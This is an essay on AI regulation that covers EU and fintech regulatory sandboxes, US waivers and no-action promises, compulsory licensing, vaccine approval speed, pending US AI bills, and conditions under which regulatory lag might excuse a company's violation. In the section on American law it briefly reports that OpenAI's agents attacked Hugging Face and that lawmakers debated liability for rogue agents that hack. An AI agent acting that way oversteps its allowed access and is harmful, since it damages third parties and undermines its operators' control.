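A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under an official's supervision, with some rules relaxed. (Programmers also call an isolated test environment a sandbox, but the two are unrelated.) The EU's version works as follows under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*:

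1. The company and a national authority agree on a written plan for the test, including its safeguards.
2. The company develops and tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The plan may allow tests in real-world conditions.
3. The authority advises the company and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the company can't reduce a serious risk, the authority can stop the test.
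4. The authority writes a report at the end. The company can use it as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, and other officials must take it into account, which should speed up their approval.

A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox. It must still pay for any damage it causes to others. It is protected from fines under another law only if the officials responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance on it. Such a sandbox would therefore not have excused Anthropic's pirated books or xAI's turbines.

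Few companies have been able to use a sandbox. Every member state originally had to have one by August 2026, but the June vote moved the deadline to August 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had one running and 16 of the 27 countries had announced no plans. Spain received 44 applications, and 11 systems had completed the programme when it closed in June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026). The EU's AI Office may also open a sandbox for systems built on general-purpose models, but small companies would have priority over a developer like OpenAI.

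### What the British sandbox achieved

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator created the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries have followed. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that start-ups raised 15 per cent more capital after entering the British sandbox. *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, their article for VoxEU, puts this at about $700,000 over two years, compared with start-ups that entered later. The chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 per cent. If quarters were independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40 per cent (1 − 0.939⁸) to about 54 per cent (1 − 0.908⁸).

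Small and young companies gained most, while companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that part of the benefit was free legal advice.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are less convinced that the sandbox helped the companies in it. They found that participants did better than similar start-ups outside the sandbox, but no better than they had done before joining, so the regulator may just have admitted promising companies. However, their comparison of fundraising covered only 38 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

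They did find that more start-ups entered an industry, and raised more money, after one company in it had joined the sandbox. This may be because the regulator's decisions also help competitors. After it let a crowdfunding platform check its investors' knowledge with online quizzes, other platforms could expect to be allowed to do the same.

Neither study measured how much sooner products reached customers or how many customers came to harm, and the amount investors put in is only a rough guide to either.

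### Waivers, promises and compulsory licences

Nuro asked the US government in October 2018 to exempt its vehicle from the rules on mirrors and windscreens. It got the exemption 16 months later, for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. General Motors asked in 2022 for permission to build a driverless car without a steering wheel, and still had no decision when it shelved the car in July 2024.

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a broader scheme in September 2025. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. Companies could then seek a waiver before breaking a rule. But the companies with the best lawyers and political connections would probably get the most waivers, and over ten years the industry could come to depend on an exemption meant to be temporary. Mississippi, for example, has already allowed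 some of xAI's temporary turbines to stay longer.

The VoxEU article also warns that sandboxes can put companies outside them at a disadvantage, and Marcelin adds that developers may choose the country with the laxest sandbox. A government could limit favouritism by publishing every waiver and giving competitors the same terms. It could keep waivers from becoming permanent by having them expire unless legislators change the underlying rule.

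Officials can also say in advance that they don't plan to enforce a law. In 2017 the US consumer finance regulator told Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, that it had no present intention of acting against it under the main fair-lending law. Upstart agreed to share its results. Two years later the regulator reported that Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. The public learned something about how the new method performed without anyone defying the regulator.

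Such a promise protects a company only from the official who makes it. Mississippi's regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no permit, but a federal judge has held that the regulator's position does not bind her court. If officials announced that they would ignore a law altogether, they would also be overruling the legislators who passed it.

For copyright, legislators could create a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work without permission for a fixed fee. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that makers of piano rolls didn't infringe composers' copyright. A year later Congress gave composers control over the first recording of a song and let anyone make later ones for two cents a copy. Musicians still record cover versions under a later version of that rule.

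With a licence like this for AI training, developers wouldn't have to negotiate with millions of authors, and authors whose unregistered books were left out of the Anthropic settlement could also be paid. But authors would lose the right to refuse, and officials would have to set the fee. In 2025 the US Copyright Office advised against intervening yet, because developers and publishers were already making voluntary deals. Anthropic didn't need a new law to get books lawfully, and it later bought and scanned millions of printed ones.

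### Eleven months to a vaccine

The Covid-19 vaccines are probably the best example of moving fast within the law. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine for emergency use on December 11. Earlier vaccines had taken at least four years. Pfizer and BioNTech still tested theirs on about 44,000 volunteers, and the FDA asked for at least two months of safety data on half the volunteers.

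Much of the time saved on Covid vaccines came from doing steps in parallel. Companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments agreed to buy them in advance. Emergency authorisation saved a little over eight months more, since the FDA didn't give full approval until August 2021. That is slightly longer than the seven months xAI gained by running turbines without a permit.

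The emergency procedure was available because Congress had created it in 2004. Legislators could likewise decide now what a developer would have to prove before using an unapproved model in an emergency. They should also decide who pays for any harm. A 2005 law protected the vaccine makers from most lawsuits and sent people with serious injuries to a government fund, which has paid very few of them.

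Amodei wants faster approval for ordinary medicines too. He says drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and suggests that regulators set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some tests. If reforms cut that time by a tenth without making drugs less safe, each new drug would arrive about nine months sooner. This would do more to help AI save lives quickly than opening a data centre seven months early.

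### American law at the end of 2026

State legislators have so far moved faster than Congress. California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and Amodei says Anthropic helped pass another in Illinois in early 2026. The table compares the California and New York laws with the main federal proposals. Its federal rows draw on Restrepo; *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026); *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026); *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026); and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

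| Measure | Stage | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties; developers report incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Published frameworks and incident reports; licensed outside auditors for the very largest developers |
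| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Developers must be able to shut their models down; the government can order emergency action |
| Senate negotiators' draft | September 2026 | A duty of care; power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced by October 1, 2026 | Criminal and civil liability for operators and developers whose agents hack |
| CLAIM Act | Announced October 2026 | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |

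The sponsors of the kill switch bill introduced it within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But passing a bill takes much longer than drafting one. On September 30, more than two months later, a Senate subcommittee was still debating who should be liable for rogue agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley said he wanted developers to answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, while Ohm recommended strict liability for developers. Several other Republicans worried about falling behind China. The day before, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding".

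Congress is also divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single federal law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Senator Murphy's office has announced a bill to reverse Trump's policy, arguing that states shouldn't suffer for acting while Congress decides.

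A single national standard would make it easier for companies to know what the law requires. But if Congress cancelled the state laws before it had binding rules to replace them, the dangers those laws address would again be unregulated.

Amodei wants Congress to go further than the disclosure laws. He proposes that outside experts test every model above a computing threshold for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could accelerate these risks. The government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

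In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), technology adviser Eric Miller compares the plan to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheaper copies. He argues that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the rules.

Amodei's computing threshold would exempt nearly all ten-person start-ups, because they can't afford to train models large enough to reach it. Miller has a stronger case when he speaks for developers of open models. Some of them train very large models but earn little because they give the weights away, so the cost of testing would hurt them more than it would hurt Anthropic. A rule that helps Anthropic may still be good, but legislators should take advice on the threshold and the tests from people who don't compete with open models.

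### When lag excuses a violation

Even if a law really forbids something harmless and nobody has changed it, Hughes would usually expect a company to obey it while campaigning for reform. Someone who thinks such a delay can sometimes excuse a violation should still ask the company to meet five conditions.

A company should be exempted from a rule only if the rule doesn't serve its purpose in that case. Mirrors help a driver to see, so a vehicle with no driver can do without them. Limits on turbine exhaust protect the people who breathe it, and xAI's neighbours needed that protection whatever the electricity was for. A company can easily persuade itself that an expensive rule is pointless, so independent experts should be able to reach the same conclusion.

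The company must also have had no chance of getting an exemption in time. Nuro got its exemption, so it would have had no excuse for breaking the rule on mirrors while it waited. General Motors would have had a better excuse, because it waited two years without getting a decision. "In time" should mean before other people suffer from the delay. If it meant before a competitor got ahead, any company in a race could claim the excuse. xAI's subsidiary can hardly blame slow officials, since it didn't apply for the Southaven permit until three weeks after the first turbines arrived.

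An open violation lets officials object, victims make claims, and the public judge whether the rule is out of date. Anthropic's secret downloads allowed none of this. xAI told Mississippi's regulator about its turbines, but its opponents relied on thermal images to show how many were running. A company that hides its conduct probably doesn't expect others to agree that the rule is out of date.

The harm must be small and reversible, because the company may be mistaken about everything else. If Nuro's vehicle had turned out to need mirrors, the company could have fitted them. Nobody can undo an asthma attack or recall a model whose weights are public. The harm should also stay small even if every company in the same position does the same thing. One unpermitted turbine may have little effect on a city's air, but 57 might make it noticeably worse.

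Finally, the company must accept the penalty, even though punishing someone for breaking a pointless rule achieves little and may seem unfair. The company alone decided that the rule was pointless, and the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to be sure. It can still argue in court that it broke no law, and a judge or legislature that agrees the rule is obsolete can reduce the penalty. The company should also give up any advantage it gained over rivals that obeyed the rule. Otherwise, it could meet this condition just by budgeting for the fine.
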